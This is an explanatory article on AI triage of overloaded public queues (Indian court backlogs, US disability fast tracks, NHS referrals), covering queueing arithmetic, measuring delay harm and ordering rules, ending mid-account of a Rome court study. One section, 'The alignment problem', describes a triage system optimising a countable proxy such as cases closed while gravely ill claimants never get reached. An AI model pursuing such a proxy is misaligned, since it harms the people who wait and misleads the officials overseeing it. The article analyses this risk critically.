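# AI triage of overloaded public queues: ordering court cases, benefit claims and hospital referrals when waiting does harm

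## What an AI triage system does to a public queue

Triage means sorting waiting cases by urgency, so that staff first see the people whom delay would hurt most. Hospitals use the word, while courts and benefit offices do much the same under names like listing or expediting. In AI triage, software does part of the sorting. It gives each case a triage score, a number or category that sets its place in the queue, and staff work in that order unless somebody changes it.

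Public bodies turn to such software because they have more cases than their staff can read. *Inside India's courts, AI's growing role sparks concern* (Pandit and Zaffar, 2026) reports that India's courts have about 55 million pending cases, more than 180,000 of which have been in trial for over thirty years. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses software to scan about two million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, according to *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (PublicTechnology, 2025).

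### Arrivals, capacity and backlog

If a benefit office has one examiner who completes ten claims a day on average, its capacity is ten claims a day. Its load is the number of claims arriving each day divided by that capacity, and its backlog is the claims it has received but not yet decided.

If nine claims arrive on an average day, the load is 0.9 and the examiner seems to have a tenth of her time to spare. The spare time does her less good than one would think. Claims arrive irregularly and some take far longer than others. On a quiet morning she runs out of work, and she cannot save those hours for later. On a busy one the claims pile up, and with room for only one extra claim a day the pile takes a long time to clear. Under the usual textbook assumptions about how irregular arrivals and working times are, the office would average:

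| Claims arriving per day | Load | Backlog | Working days from arrival to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 0.95 | 19 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 0.99 | 99 | 10 |

Going from 9 claims a day to 9.9 adds a tenth to the work but multiplies the average backlog by eleven. At ten a day or more, the backlog has no stable average and grows without limit. At eleven a day, it grows by about one claim every working day, whatever order the examiner takes them in. Some real queues are in roughly this condition. Pandit and Zaffar cite a 2018 Indian government paper estimating that the courts would need 324 years to clear their backlog at the rates of that time.

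Reordering a queue does not increase its capacity. Suppose an office that decides ten claims a day has forty waiting and moves the last one to the front. That claimant gains nearly four days, and the thirty-nine people she passes lose a tenth of a day each, which adds up to exactly what she gains. The move is worthwhile if her delay harm, the loss she suffers for each further day of waiting, is well above theirs. If the system's score wrongly put it that high, the other thirty-nine wait longer without good reason.

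Radiology departments already face this trade-off when they use software that spots signs of a particular condition on a scan and moves that scan up the reading list. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates reading lists with several such devices running at once. Patients with the targeted conditions are diagnosed faster, while patients with other conditions wait longer. The added wait depends on how common each condition is, how long a scan takes to read, how accurate the devices are and how busy the department is. Evaluators who measure waits only for the targeted patients will miss the delay to everybody else.

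A strict ranking can also leave some people's cases waiting forever, a problem called indefinite postponement. If eleven claims arrive each day, the software marks ten of them urgent, and the examiner can decide only ten, the examiner never reaches the eleventh because the next day's urgent claims go ahead of it.

Software can still add capacity indirectly, by taking over sorting that skilled staff used to do. Roberts (2026), in *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, makes this case for hospital specialists, who in most services read the referral letters themselves and lose an hour of clinical work for every hour of reading.

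### Four things called triage

Officials and vendors use the one word for four operations, and only two of them leave the eventual decision alone.

The simplest function of an AI triage system is to order a queue. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* tool scans Universal Credit messages and flags those that may indicate a risk of harm so that staff can answer them sooner. Unflagged messages stay in the queue, so the flag affects only when staff read a message.

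A body may instead pick out cases for a fast track. The US Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits, has done this nationwide since February 2008. A computer model screens new claims to find those where approval is highly likely and the medical evidence is readily available. According to the agency's *Quick Disability Determinations (QDD)*, some approvals take days instead of months. The legal test for disability is the same on the fast track, so here too the software is supposed to affect only timing.

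Sending people to another service differs from reordering a queue. A new triage tool in the NHS App, the English health service's phone app, asks patients adaptive questions and can direct them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice. A patient sent to a pharmacy has left the queue for the doctor, which changes the outcome. NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* also describes how the tool passes information to clinicians so that they can prioritise. Because the tool does both, a good result on the ordering does not show that the redirections were safe.

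A triage system can also screen people out, so that they get nothing from the service. Few public bodies say their systems do this, and some explicitly deny it. NHS England is combining requests for specialist advice and hospital referrals into a single route, and in 2026 it wrote to family doctors who feared that the change would keep their patients out of hospital clinics. The letter, *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, rules out using advice to refuse referrals. It also says that there is no national diversion target, and that a published figure of at least 25% is an estimate of the share of patients specialists could help without a hospital appointment.

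Timing and outcome are less separate than these descriptions suggest. Delay can do lasting damage, as it does to joints in untreated inflammatory arthritis. And when there is not enough for everyone, ordering people also excludes some of them. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) models an agency with a fixed number of places, in housing for instance, that serves the top-ranked category first and works down. Everyone above the cutoff gets a place, people in the cutoff category have an equal chance at the remaining places, and everyone below it gets none. The ranking and the shortage together exclude the lower categories, although nobody in the model decided to exclude them.

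### Three kinds of system

A points formula is the oldest and simplest kind. People decide how many points each fact earns, and the case with the highest total goes first. Anyone with the file can redo the sum. The Social Security Administration runs a related but even simpler system called Compassionate Allowances, a second fast track based on a fixed list of grave conditions. Software compares the conditions a claimant reports with the list, by name, synonym or abbreviation, and fast-tracks the claim if it finds a match (Social Security Administration, *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Processes*, 2023). The software can miss a misspelt diagnosis, but the reason is easy to find afterwards, and staff at the deciding agency can add the claim by hand.

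In a predictor, the weights are set by a statistical procedure rather than a person. The procedure works them out from past cases whose results the agency knows, and the model then estimates the same kind of result, called the prediction target, for each new case. The choice of target matters a great deal. Two examples of predictors are the Quick Disability Determinations model and DWP's message tool, which estimates risk of harm from what a claimant has typed.

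The newest kind is a language model that reads the letter or file and follows written instructions. DWP uses one, the *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*, to read about 25,000 scanned letters a day and flag people who may need urgent help. Roberts tested 23 language models on twenty referral letters that a rheumatologist had composed, asking each model to choose among five categories, from "within a day" to "within twelve months". The fuller of the two instructions told the model to "make patients wait as long as possible" short of death or damage to a vital organ, and to ignore pain and social circumstances. Another hospital might well count pain, and could tell the model to do so in one sentence of English.

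The best models in that test agreed with the specialists' consensus on eighteen of the twenty letters, but the set was small, the letters were invented, and on eight of them either of two neighbouring categories counted as right. The consensus was also an imprecise standard, since the four specialists, working separately, had all picked the same category only half the time. Hospitals had been slow to adopt earlier software of this sort. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, searched for studies up to February 2024 and found ten that compared referral-reading software with human triage. Eight described prototypes, and one system was running in a live hospital.

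### A disability claim from interview to decision

Suppose a warehouse worker with advanced heart failure applies for US disability benefits. A claims representative at a local field office enters his conditions in the worker's own words, taking care with abbreviations because the scoring model needs complete information. When the representative transfers the file to the state agency that will decide the claim, the software scores it automatically, and an alert appears on the screen if it qualifies for the fast track. The Social Security Administration's *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024) forbids the representative to tell the worker that his claim was selected unless he asks.

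Under the Social Security Administration's *Compassionate Allowances (CAL) and Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Fast-Track Case Development* (2023), his place in the queue now means that the state agency should start work within one working day of receiving the file and chase missing medical records after seven days, then again after another seven.

A human examiner decides the claim. The governing regulation, the Social Security Administration's *Quick Disability Determinations* (2007), requires her to rely only on the evidence in the file and apply the ordinary rules on disability. If she cannot approve the claim in full, it goes back to the regular procedure, so the score can lead to an early approval but not an early denial.

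Staff can also override the software by moving a case from where the system placed it. According to the Social Security Administration's *Adding and Modifying Compassionate Allowances (CAL) Status* (2024), the state agency may take a flagged claim off the fast track, with a supervisor's approval and a reason from a fixed list, and may put it back the same way. No one may add a claim that the model did not flag. Staff can therefore correct a false alarm, a routine case that the system ranked as urgent, but for an urgent case that it missed they have to use another route, such as Compassionate Allowances or the separate procedure for terminal illness.

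### The court case and the hospital referral

In the disability queue, the claimant waits, a federal model ranks the claims and a state examiner decides them. The court queue divides these roles differently. In India, those waiting include hundreds of thousands of undertrial prisoners, people in jail whom no court has convicted, and senior judges do much of the ranking. The Chief Justice is "master of the roster", with power over which judges hear which cases. Hindustan Times' *Two cases moved from judge's bench* (2026) explained this power after two cases were reassigned in November 2026. Roy's *Supreme Court notifies fresh roster* reports that a new roster in July 2026 reserved four benches for the oldest cases.

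Software may soon have a larger part in this. Draft rules from the Supreme Court's AI committee would allow courts to use AI for preparing cause lists (the lists of cases due for hearing), scheduling and "docket prioritisation", but no judicial outcome could rest on an algorithm alone, according to The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026). The drafters treat ranking as administration, which is easier to accept for a land dispute than for a prisoner who will spend more months in a cell if the hearing is later.

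When a GP refers a patient to an English hospital, a consultant's team both ranks the referral and decides what happens next. The team should act within two working days if the referral is urgent and five if it is routine. The next step may be an appointment, a test, or advice to the GP without an appointment. Software that proposes an urgency category is therefore helping with a step very close to the clinical decision.

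Another tool, the pretrial risk score used in American criminal courts, estimates how likely an accused person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if a judge releases them before trial. It is relevant to queues because it helps decide whether people wait for trial in jail or at home.

### The alignment problem

Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues a stand-in for what the people responsible for it intend. In a public queue, the stand-in is usually something the office already counts, such as cases closed or average processing time. The office owes the public timely decisions, equal treatment of people in similar positions, and a real chance to contest their place in the queue, all of which are harder to count.

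A triage system can increase the number of claims an office closes while leaving seriously ill claimants waiting, even if nobody intends this. Suppose an examiner works eight hours a day, a simple claim takes half an hour and a complicated one takes two hours. She can close sixteen simple claims or four complicated ones in a day. A system built to maximise closures will put the simple claims first. If sixteen of them arrive every day, the office will report excellent monthly figures, but she will never open a complicated claim, however ill the claimant.

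Published results tend to be of this countable kind. *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026) reports that the average processing time for initial disability claims has fallen by 40 days since fiscal year 2024, and that the backlog is 23% smaller. Those are large gains, and a shorter queue helps most people in it. But an average can fall while the hardest claims wait longer, and these two figures don't show whether that happened. NHS England reports that a trial of the NHS App tool at one GP practice cut the number of people queuing on the phone by 29%. That figure doesn't show whether the sickest callers saw a doctor any sooner, which is what triage is meant to improve.

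The disability fast track has the same gap in its design. Its model flags claims that examiners will probably approve and can document quickly. If a gravely ill claimant has records at six different clinics, examiners may be likely to approve his claim but unable to document it quickly, and it then waits with the routine claims.

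## Measuring what waiting costs

The disability model's score does not estimate how much waiting harms a claimant. An agency that wants to prioritize the people whom waiting harms most has to measure that harm. It should do so before it designs a score, because a working triage system changes who waits and makes the harm much harder to measure.

Delay harm is the loss that each further day of waiting adds, or the slope on a graph of total loss against days waited. It can change as the wait goes on, and it is different from how badly off a person already is. A man with an old, stable spinal injury may be more disabled than a woman with early inflammatory arthritis, yet a month's delay at the clinic may do him little harm and leave her without the use of a joint.

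### Four shapes of delay harm

Detention does harm at a roughly steady rate, because each day of waiting is another day without freedom. In September 2026 India's Supreme Court considered the case of a man who had spent eight years, or about 2,900 days, in custody without a verdict. The judges expressed shock but refused him bail because of his record and ordered a faster trial (Anjum, 2026, *Supreme Court Expresses Shock At 8 Year Custody Of Undertrial*). Counting days probably understates the harm, since a long detention may also end a job or a marriage, but it gives a minimum.

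Other losses barely grow at first, then climb as the wait continues. US disability benefits cannot begin until five months after the disability does, and only then can an approved applicant try out a return to work without risking the benefit. A decision in the third month instead of the second therefore changes little. In *Does Delay Cause Decay?*, Autor, Maestas and colleagues (2017) detected no effect of slower decisions on later employment among approved applicants who heard within the five months. For those who heard after that, each additional month of processing cut the later employment rate by 0.46 percentage points.

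At a cliff, delay does almost no harm until a certain date and then a great deal at once. A tenant facing eviction on 1 March loses little if a judge hears her request to stop it on 20 February instead of 10 February, but she loses her home if the hearing is on 2 March. For some disability applicants, the deadline is their death, and nobody knows the date in advance. *Social Security Disability* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, counted 109,725 people who appealed against a refusal between fiscal years 2008 and 2019 and died before the final decision. Their families could continue the appeals for back payments, but any money came too late to support the applicants.

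A loss can also level off. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) studied 6.7 million patients who visited major accident and emergency (A&E) departments in England in 2021–22. ONS's *Association between time spent in emergency care and 30-day post-discharge mortality, England* (2025) compares their odds of dying within 30 days of leaving A&E with the odds after a two-hour stay:

| Hours in A&E | Odds of death relative to a two-hour stay | Average rise per hour since the row above |
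|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | – |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| 12 | 2.1 | 0.07 |

The odds rise fastest between the third and sixth hours. They are still rising at twelve hours, but less than half as fast.

### What India's backlog figures measure

India counts its pending court cases more thoroughly than it measures how waiting affects people. In July 2026, the law minister told parliament that 56.4 million cases were pending (Pandey, *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court*). By November the total had passed 58 million, and nearly a quarter of judges' posts in the High Courts and district courts were vacant (Mohanty, 2026, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*).

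Most of these cases, about 49.8 million in July, are in the district courts. The 25 High Courts have another 6.4 million, and Thyagarajan's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* gives the government's figures for their age. Roughly four in five High Court cases are more than a year old, nearly half are more than five years old, and a quarter are more than ten. Across all the courts, about 162,000 cases are more than thirty years old, fewer than the 180,000 reported in April. The Allahabad High Court has a fifth of the High Court backlog but two-thirds of the High Court cases over thirty years old.

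Official and independent sources disagree on whether India's courts are keeping up with new cases. The government's Press Information Bureau (PIB) states in *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026) that the courts consistently close more cases than people file each year. Figures for 2024 from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy think tank, contradict this. Its *AI in Legal Processes and Prosecution Preparedness* counts 24.46 million new cases and 23.46 million closed in the district courts, and 2.40 million new and 2.26 million closed in the High Courts. The combined load (new cases divided by closed cases) was about 1.04, which added more than a million cases to a backlog of some 52 million. The later backlog totals fit the think tank's account better, because a backlog cannot grow while courts close more cases than they receive, unless the count has widened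 to include more cases.

Neither set of figures measures harm, since a dispute over a boundary wall and the trial of a man in jail each count as one case. People held in jail until their trial need to be counted separately. They make up 73% of India's prisoners, according to *Overcrowded & unconvicted* (Siddhu, 2026).

How much a prisoner loses by waiting also depends on the verdict, which nobody knows yet. If the court convicts him, the time he has served will usually count towards his sentence, but if it acquits him, he has lost all that time. Pandit and Zaffar describe three men who had spent 38 years in prison when a High Court acquitted them last year of a murder committed in 1982.

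The wait may not end at the hearing either. Hindustan Times' *SC directs Uttar Pradesh to identify undertrial prisoners languishing in jails* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Supreme Court told Uttar Pradesh to identify prisoners who were still in jail although courts had granted them bail. A listing system that stops counting at the bail order would record those cases as finished, so a court that wants to measure how delay harms prisoners has to count the time until they are released.

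### Why waiting can look harmless

If a queue already takes the sickest first, comparing people who waited a long time with people who did not is a misleading way to measure the harm of waiting. The comparison can even make waiting look beneficial, because the people seen soonest were the sickest to begin with.

GAO quotes figures from Social Security's actuaries showing that in 2017 the annual death rate among people waiting for a disability hearing was 0.919%. Among people already approved, in their first two years of entitlement, it was 3.56%, nearly four times as high. The rates differ because claimants with terminal conditions tend to win at the first decision and leave the queue, while only about half of those who reach a hearing turn out to meet the legal test for disability.

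Employment records are misleading in the same way. In the data that Autor and colleagues used, applicants approved at the first decision had waited 3.6 months on average, and 9.7% of them were working three years later. Applicants refused at the first decision waited 19.1 months on average, including appeals, and 29.4% of them were working. Examiners had refused these applicants because they seemed more able to work, and those who never won benefits had more need to work, so their higher employment rate doesn't show that waiting longer helps people find jobs.

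Analysts can adjust for whatever the records contain, such as age and diagnosis, but not for what a triage nurse saw and did not write down. ONS left out patients in the most urgent category, "immediate", because so many of them die soon after arrival that including them would have made very short stays look deadly.

Court records can err in the other direction, making waiting look more harmful than it is. The Takshashila Institution notes that Indian district judges earn points for disposing of cases. This gives them a reason to take the easy ones first. If they do, the hard cases wait longest, and any bad outcomes may be due to the difficulty of the cases rather than the wait.

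Simple counts of misfortune have a different weakness, the lack of any comparison. About 48,000 people filed for bankruptcy between fiscal years 2014 and 2019 while their disability appeals were pending, 1.3% of those who appealed. The agency eventually approved benefits for 44.6% of these bankrupt applicants, or about 21,000 people. That is a serious failure whatever caused the bankruptcies. But another 45,000 applicants had filed for bankruptcy before they claimed and 90,000 did so after their final decision, and GAO did not try to establish how many bankruptcies the wait caused.

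The annual death rate among people with pending appeals rose from 0.52% in 2011 to 0.72% in 2018, and the median time from claim to end of appeal rose from 561 days for claims filed in 2010 to 839 for those filed in 2015. The longer waits may not explain the higher death rate, because the applicants may also have been getting older and GAO's rates are not adjusted for age.

### Fast and slow examiners

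To avoid this trap, a researcher needs people who waited longer for a reason unrelated to their condition. Autor and colleagues found such a reason in how state offices assign disability claims. Within an office, and among claims for the same broad type of impairment, which examiner gets a claim is largely a matter of chance. Claimants who happen to get a slow examiner wait longer. An examiner near the slow end of the range takes an average of 1.9 months longer per case than one near the fast end.

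The economists took about a million claims that received a first decision in 2005. They left out claims flagged for faster handling, such as those involving terminal illness, because those waiting times are not random. They predicted each claimant's wait from the examiner's average speed and followed the claimants' earnings in tax records up to 2011.

The central step is to divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in waiting time. Suppose that claimants with slow examiners wait two months longer than claimants with fast ones, and are 0.78 percentage points less likely to work later. Each extra month of waiting then lowers the likelihood of working by 0.39 percentage points.

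This works only if slow and fast examiners don't differ in any other way that affects later employment. If slow examiners also approved more claims, the benefits themselves might keep people out of work. Autor and colleagues found that an examiner's speed was unrelated to how often he or she approved claims, and they could not reject the hypothesis that claims were assigned to examiners at random within offices. As always with this design, some doubt remains. A slow examiner might demand more medical examinations, and if these discouraged people from working, the study's estimate of the effect of delay would include that effect too.

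The study estimates that each month of delay reduced employment by 0.39 percentage points among applicants approved at the first decision. Few people on disability benefits work, so this amounts to a 4% fall in the group's employment. Each month of delay also reduced their later earnings by $126 a year, or 8.6%, and the loss of employment was still present six years after they applied. Across all applicants, approved and refused, the effect on employment was 0.31 points a month. The whole process took 13.5 months on average, so it reduced employment by about 4.2 points three years after the first decision and 1.6 points six years after it.

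The likely mechanism is that applicants stay out of work to protect their claims, since earning more than about $1,000 a month while a claim is open risks a refusal. Their skills may fade, they may lose interest in working, or employers may become wary of the gap in their employment. The study cannot separate these explanations.

An agency can use such an estimate to value a shorter wait. *Celebrating 70 Years of Disability* (Social Security Administration, 2026) reports a 40-day fall in the wait for a first decision since January 2025. If the 2005 rates still held, and all 40 days fell after the fifth month of disability, about six more of every thousand people approved at that stage would be working in a later year. This benefit is modest and covers only employment. An applicant who was never going to work again shows no loss in this study, however badly she needed the money, so an agency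 that measured the harm of delay only by lost employment would rank her last.

The same approach could work in other queues. Mohanty describes Indian courtrooms where hundreds of cases wait because the judge has retired, and a former judge told her that filling a High Court vacancy can take one to three years. A judge's retirement date has nothing to do with the merits of the waiting cases, so researchers could compare them with similar cases before a sitting judge in the same building and see what happened to the people involved. They would need to do this before the court starts using a triage score, because chance no longer decides who waits once software sends urgent cases to judges who are free.

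### Waiting for a hospital bed

The main English studies of emergency waits have no such lottery and rely on statistical adjustment. *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department* (Jones, Moulton, Swift and colleagues, 2022) covered 5.2 million people admitted through major emergency departments between April 2016 and March 2018. The researchers compared the number who died within 30 days with the number expected given the patients' age, other illnesses, deprivation and similar factors, and how crowded the department was. Mortality rose linearly as the wait from arrival to admission increased from five hours to twelve, beyond which there was no accurate data. The researchers estimated one extra death for every 82 patients whose move to a ward was delayed beyond six to eight hours.

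The straight line differs from the flattening curve in the ONS figures, possibly because ONS also included people whom the hospital sent home. A department that wants to use a curve to rank patients has to estimate it for the patients it will rank.

Moulton, one of the researchers, said in Relias Media's *Long Waits Raise Risk of Death for Admitted Patients* that "to prove cause and effect is very difficult." Patients who need unusual tests or specialist advice may both wait longer and be more likely to die. Moulton still saw good reason to limit stays to five or six hours.

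A more recent study, *Medical patient boarding in the emergency department as a source of crowding* (Howlett, Cameron and Wood, 2026), removes part of that problem by measuring only the time patients waited for a bed after their assessment in the emergency department. Among 49,034 medical admissions at three English departments, each additional four hours of waiting was associated with 8.4% higher odds of death within 30 days. In a commentary on the study, Howlett and colleagues estimate that this amounts to one extra death for every 69 patients who wait more than four hours for a bed. In the study, 56% of patients waited that long.

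The study also found that each four-hour wait for a bed was associated with 8.6 more hours on the ward afterwards. If the delay causes the longer stay, it leaves fewer beds for the next patients. In a typical department with 25 beds, having five more patients waiting for a ward was associated with ambulances taking about eight minutes longer to reach emergencies in the second most urgent category. An estimate that counts only harm to the person waiting will miss these effects on other patients, including those outside the hospital.

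National death tolls build on ratios like these. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine (RCEM) estimates that long waits in England were associated with 15,860 excess deaths in 2025. According to the notes to *How many deaths will it take before we see a meaningful plan* (2026), RCEM assumes one extra death for every 72 of the 1,141,944 patients who waited twelve hours or more for admission, a ratio calculated for stays of eight to twelve hours. The college calls the result conservative, and it may be, because it leaves out everybody who waited less than twelve hours. But the ratio is fixed and nobody counted the deaths separately, so the almost tenfold increase in the estimate since 2015 reflects only an increase in long waits.

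A designer can also go wrong by ranking on relative risk, because the harm of delay is the loss it adds. For patients aged 20, ONS found that the odds of death were 4.6 times higher after twelve hours than after two, well above the average for all ages. But their risk after two hours was only 0.02%, so the extra ten hours add about seven deaths per 10,000 patients. For patients aged 80, the risk after two hours was 0.8%, so even if their odds rose by only half, the longer wait would add about forty deaths per 10,000.

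These hourly death rates are for people in emergency departments, and they don't measure how fast a hip deteriorates. A hospital that ranks referrals for planned care, where patients wait weeks or months, needs separate estimates for each condition.

### A month in jail against a month without income

Good studies measure each harm in its own unit, such as days of liberty, percentage points of employment or deaths per thousand, but they cannot establish how many months without income are as bad as a month in jail. Suppose a judge has one free day and must choose between a prisoner's trial and a sitting that would settle several mothers' claims for child maintenance. If she considers a month in jail as bad as three months without maintenance, the prisoner goes ahead of two mothers but not of four. Software that orders the list needs the same exchange rate between harms. If nobody sets it openly,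 it will be implicit in the formula's weights or in the past decisions used to train the model.

Converting every harm into money still involves a judgement about who should go first. Autor and colleagues found that delay did more long-term damage to the employment of disability applicants who had earned relatively well before they claimed. A system that measured harm in lost wages would tend to move them ahead of poorer applicants, and few people would defend that as a purpose of disability insurance.

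Waiting-time targets also involve judgements of this kind. Under England's four-hour standard for A&E, a hospital improves its figures by dealing with a patient who has waited three hours and fifty minutes, but not by dealing with one who has waited nine hours. RCEM's president, Ian Higginson, complains in the college's statement that departments are under pressure to concentrate on the least sick patients for the sake of "headline statistics".

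Some public bodies state which circumstances put a case ahead of others. The Social Security Administration's hearing offices flag certain appeals as critical cases and expedite them. The grounds include terminal illness and "dire need", which means a lack of food, medicine or shelter. GAO examined this practice in a later report, also called *Social Security Disability*.

Who may decide how to weigh the harms of waiting depends on the queue. Congress decided that disability applicants must go without benefits for the first five months, and the agency can set priorities only within that law. According to Pandey, India's law minister told parliament that disposing of cases is a matter for the judiciary alone. The judges who control the roster would therefore have to approve the weights in a listing tool, and the right to a speedy trial limits what they can approve. In hospital queues, doctors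 can judge which patient will deteriorate first, but the public body that runs the health service has to decide whether pain or lost wages should also count, because that depends on what the service is for.

Neither the software supplier nor the analyst who tunes the score has the authority to decide how to weigh one harm against another. They can show how the list would change if a month in jail counted as much as two, five or ten months without income. The responsible judge or official should then choose the figure and publish it with reasons, so that people further down the list know what they are being asked to accept.

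## Choosing the rule that orders the queue

Once the responsible official has decided how much a day of waiting counts for each kind of case, the office needs an ordering rule for choosing which case staff take next. The most familiar is first come, first served. It needs only a date stamp, anyone can check it, and no applicant gains by exaggerating. Its weakness is that a prisoner awaiting trial waits as long as two neighbours disputing a wall.

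### Harm per day of work

If delay harm builds up at a steady rate, staff can minimise the total by dividing each case's rate of harm by its handling time (the working time it needs) and starting with the highest result. Researchers call this the cμ rule, after the symbols for the rate of harm (c) and the speed of handling (μ).

Suppose a benefits officer has two claims to process. A family suffers 6 units of harm for each day it waits, and its claim needs three days of work. A single man suffers 4 units a day, and his claim needs one day. If she starts with the family, the man waits three days and suffers 12 units. If she starts with the man, the family waits one day and suffers 6. He should go first, although the family suffers more each day, because 4 divided by 1 is more than 6 divided by 3. In a longer queue, she can compare any two adjacent claims the same way and swap them if it helps.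 When no swap helps, the queue is in the order the rule gives, from the highest ratio of daily harm to days of work to the lowest.

If delay harms everyone equally, the rule becomes shortest first. Niu, Totschnig and Vetta (2022), in *Fair Algorithm Design*, compare this with a random order, which they treat as the fairest because nothing about a case affects its place. Random order can add a lot to the total wait. If nine cases need almost no work and a tenth needs ten days, the ten completion times add up to about 10 days when the quick cases go first. In random order they add up to about 55 days on average, because the long case holds up, on average, half of the others.

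In that example, the long case loses almost nothing by going last. Niu and colleagues prove that such a compromise always exists. If an office ensures that no case's expected finish is more than 5% later than under random order, it can still keep the total within about five times the minimum, however many cases there are. Under a purely random order, the worst-case ratio grows with the number of cases. Five times the minimum is still a lot, but that is the worst case, and most queues are much less lopsided.

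### One officer, nine-tenths busy

The effect of an ordering rule is easiest to see with a single officer. She takes a day on average to handle a case, and cases arrive at random, at an average of 0.9 a day. Her handling times follow an exponential distribution, so many cases are short, a few are very long, and the time she has already spent on a case doesn't help predict how much is left. A fifth of the cases are urgent, with a delay harm of 10 units a day, and the rest are routine, with a delay harm of 1 unit a day. She finishes each case before starting another.

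Let λ be the number of cases arriving per day, μ the number she can complete per day and ρ the load, λ divided by μ. Urgent cases on their own make up a load of ρᵤ, which here is 0.18. The average waits before she starts a case are:

- First come, first served: ρ / (μ − λ)
- Urgent cases, if they always go first: (ρ / μ) / (1 − ρᵤ)
- Routine cases, if urgent ones always go first: (ρ / μ) / ((1 − ρᵤ) × (1 − ρ))

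The term ρ / μ is the average work left on the case on her desk when a new one arrives. She is busy nine-tenths of the time, and a case in progress has a day left on average, so the term is 0.9 days. An urgent case also waits for any urgent cases ahead of it, so its formula divides by 0.82. A routine case waits for everything ahead of it and for urgent cases that arrive later and overtake it, so its formula also divides by 0.1.

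The average harm per case is each group's share of cases times its delay harm times its wait, added across the groups. Under first come, first served, that is 0.2 × 10 × 9 plus 0.8 × 1 × 9, or 25.2 units.

| Ordering rule and capacity | Urgent wait (days) | Routine wait (days) | Average wait (days) | Harm per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | 9.0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 25.2 |
| Urgent first | 1.1 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 |
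| First come, first served, 10% more capacity | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 11.5 |
| Urgent first, 10% more capacity | 0.9 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

Putting urgent cases first cuts the harm by more than half without changing the average wait, so an office that reports only its average wait would not see the benefit. Routine applicants, who outnumber urgent ones four to one, wait two days longer as a result.

Adding ten per cent more capacity, with no triage, does almost as much good as triage. Nobody waits longer than before, and the office doesn't have to score applicants, so it cannot rank anyone wrongly. The triage figures assume that the tool recognises every urgent case, which no real tool does. Urgent applicants still wait much less under triage, 1.1 days against 4.1 with extra capacity, so an office that cares mainly about the worst cases might prefer it. Which option is cheaper depends on local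 salaries and software prices. Doing both cuts the harm by more than three-quarters.

These gains depend on the queue being busy. At a load of 0.5, the average wait is only one day, and putting urgent cases first lowers the harm from 2.8 units to 2.0. The gains also depend on keeping the urgent class small. If staff or software labelled half the cases urgent, the wait would rise to 1.6 days for urgent cases and 16.4 days for routine ones.

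Taking the shortest cases first would cut the average wait from 9 days to about 3.2, if the officer could foresee exactly how long each case would take. If urgency were unrelated to handling time, harm would fall to about 9 units per case, less than if she put urgent cases first. But a case needing half a day of work would wait about one day, while a case needing five days of work would wait about 48 days. In a benefits office, the five-day case may well belong to a claimant with several illnesses and records at six clinics.

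### When harm is not steady

Dividing harm by handling time can fail badly as a rule when harm arrives all at once. Because the rule is based only on today's harm, a tenant facing eviction stays at the back of the queue until it is too late. Cases like hers need to be ordered by deadline, earliest first. That works while staff can meet every deadline. When they can't, they may spend each day on the case closest to its deadline and finish one after another slightly late.

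When the harm from waiting grows faster over time, an office can recalculate each case's harm per day as the wait goes on. A disability claim would then move up the queue after the fifth month, when delay starts to damage the claimant's chances of working again.

In the English figures, the curve flattens as waits lengthen, so each extra hour adds less harm. An emergency department that recalculated its ranking from this curve would tend to put a patient who had waited twelve hours behind a similar patient who had waited four. This may minimise future deaths, if the curve measures the effect of waiting, but the hospital would be keeping the first patient waiting because it had already failed to see him. A hospital that finds this unacceptable needs a separate limit on how long anyone can wait.

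Dividing harm by handling time also assumes that staff take up a case once and finish it. Courts seldom work that way.

### Finishing the oldest case first in Rome

At Rome's labour appeals court, an average case took 2.3 hearings, which judges used to schedule one at a time. After each hearing, the next went to the back of the judge's calendar, about nine months away, and the judge might see more than 500 other cases in the meantime. The judges were taking the oldest hearing first, which resembles first come, first served but leaves hundreds of cases half finished.

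Bray, Coviello and colleagues (2016), in *Multitasking, Multiarmed Bandits, and the Italian Judiciary*, worked out when judges should take the oldest case first and finish it before starting another. Suppose a judge has two cases that need two hearings each. If she finishes one before starting the other, they end at the second and fourth hearings, an average of three. If she alternates, one case still ends at the fourth hearing but the other ends at the third, which raises the average to 3.5.

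In real courts nobody knows how many hearings a case will need, so whether a judge should continue a case or open a new one depends on how likely the next hearing is to end it. If that likelihood rises with each hearing, she should stay with the case she has started. If it falls, because a case that drags on is probably a hard one, she should open a new one. In Rome the share of hearings that ended the case rose from 29% for first hearings to 37% for second, 45% for third and 50% for fourth. Judges also forget, and for most types of case a longer gap since the last hearing made the next one less likely to end the case.

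The president of one of the court's five sections had heard some of the researchers present earlier work, later published as *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use*. *The Inefficiency of Worker Time Use* (Coviello, Ichino and Persico, 2015) found that Italian judges who work on more trials at once take longer to complete the same workload. The president persuaded her five colleagues to change their scheduling from January 2011. When a new case arrived, they estimated how many hearings it would need, usually two to four, and booked them all immediately, at least six weeks apart so that the lawyers could prepare. The 44 judges in the other sections carried on as before.

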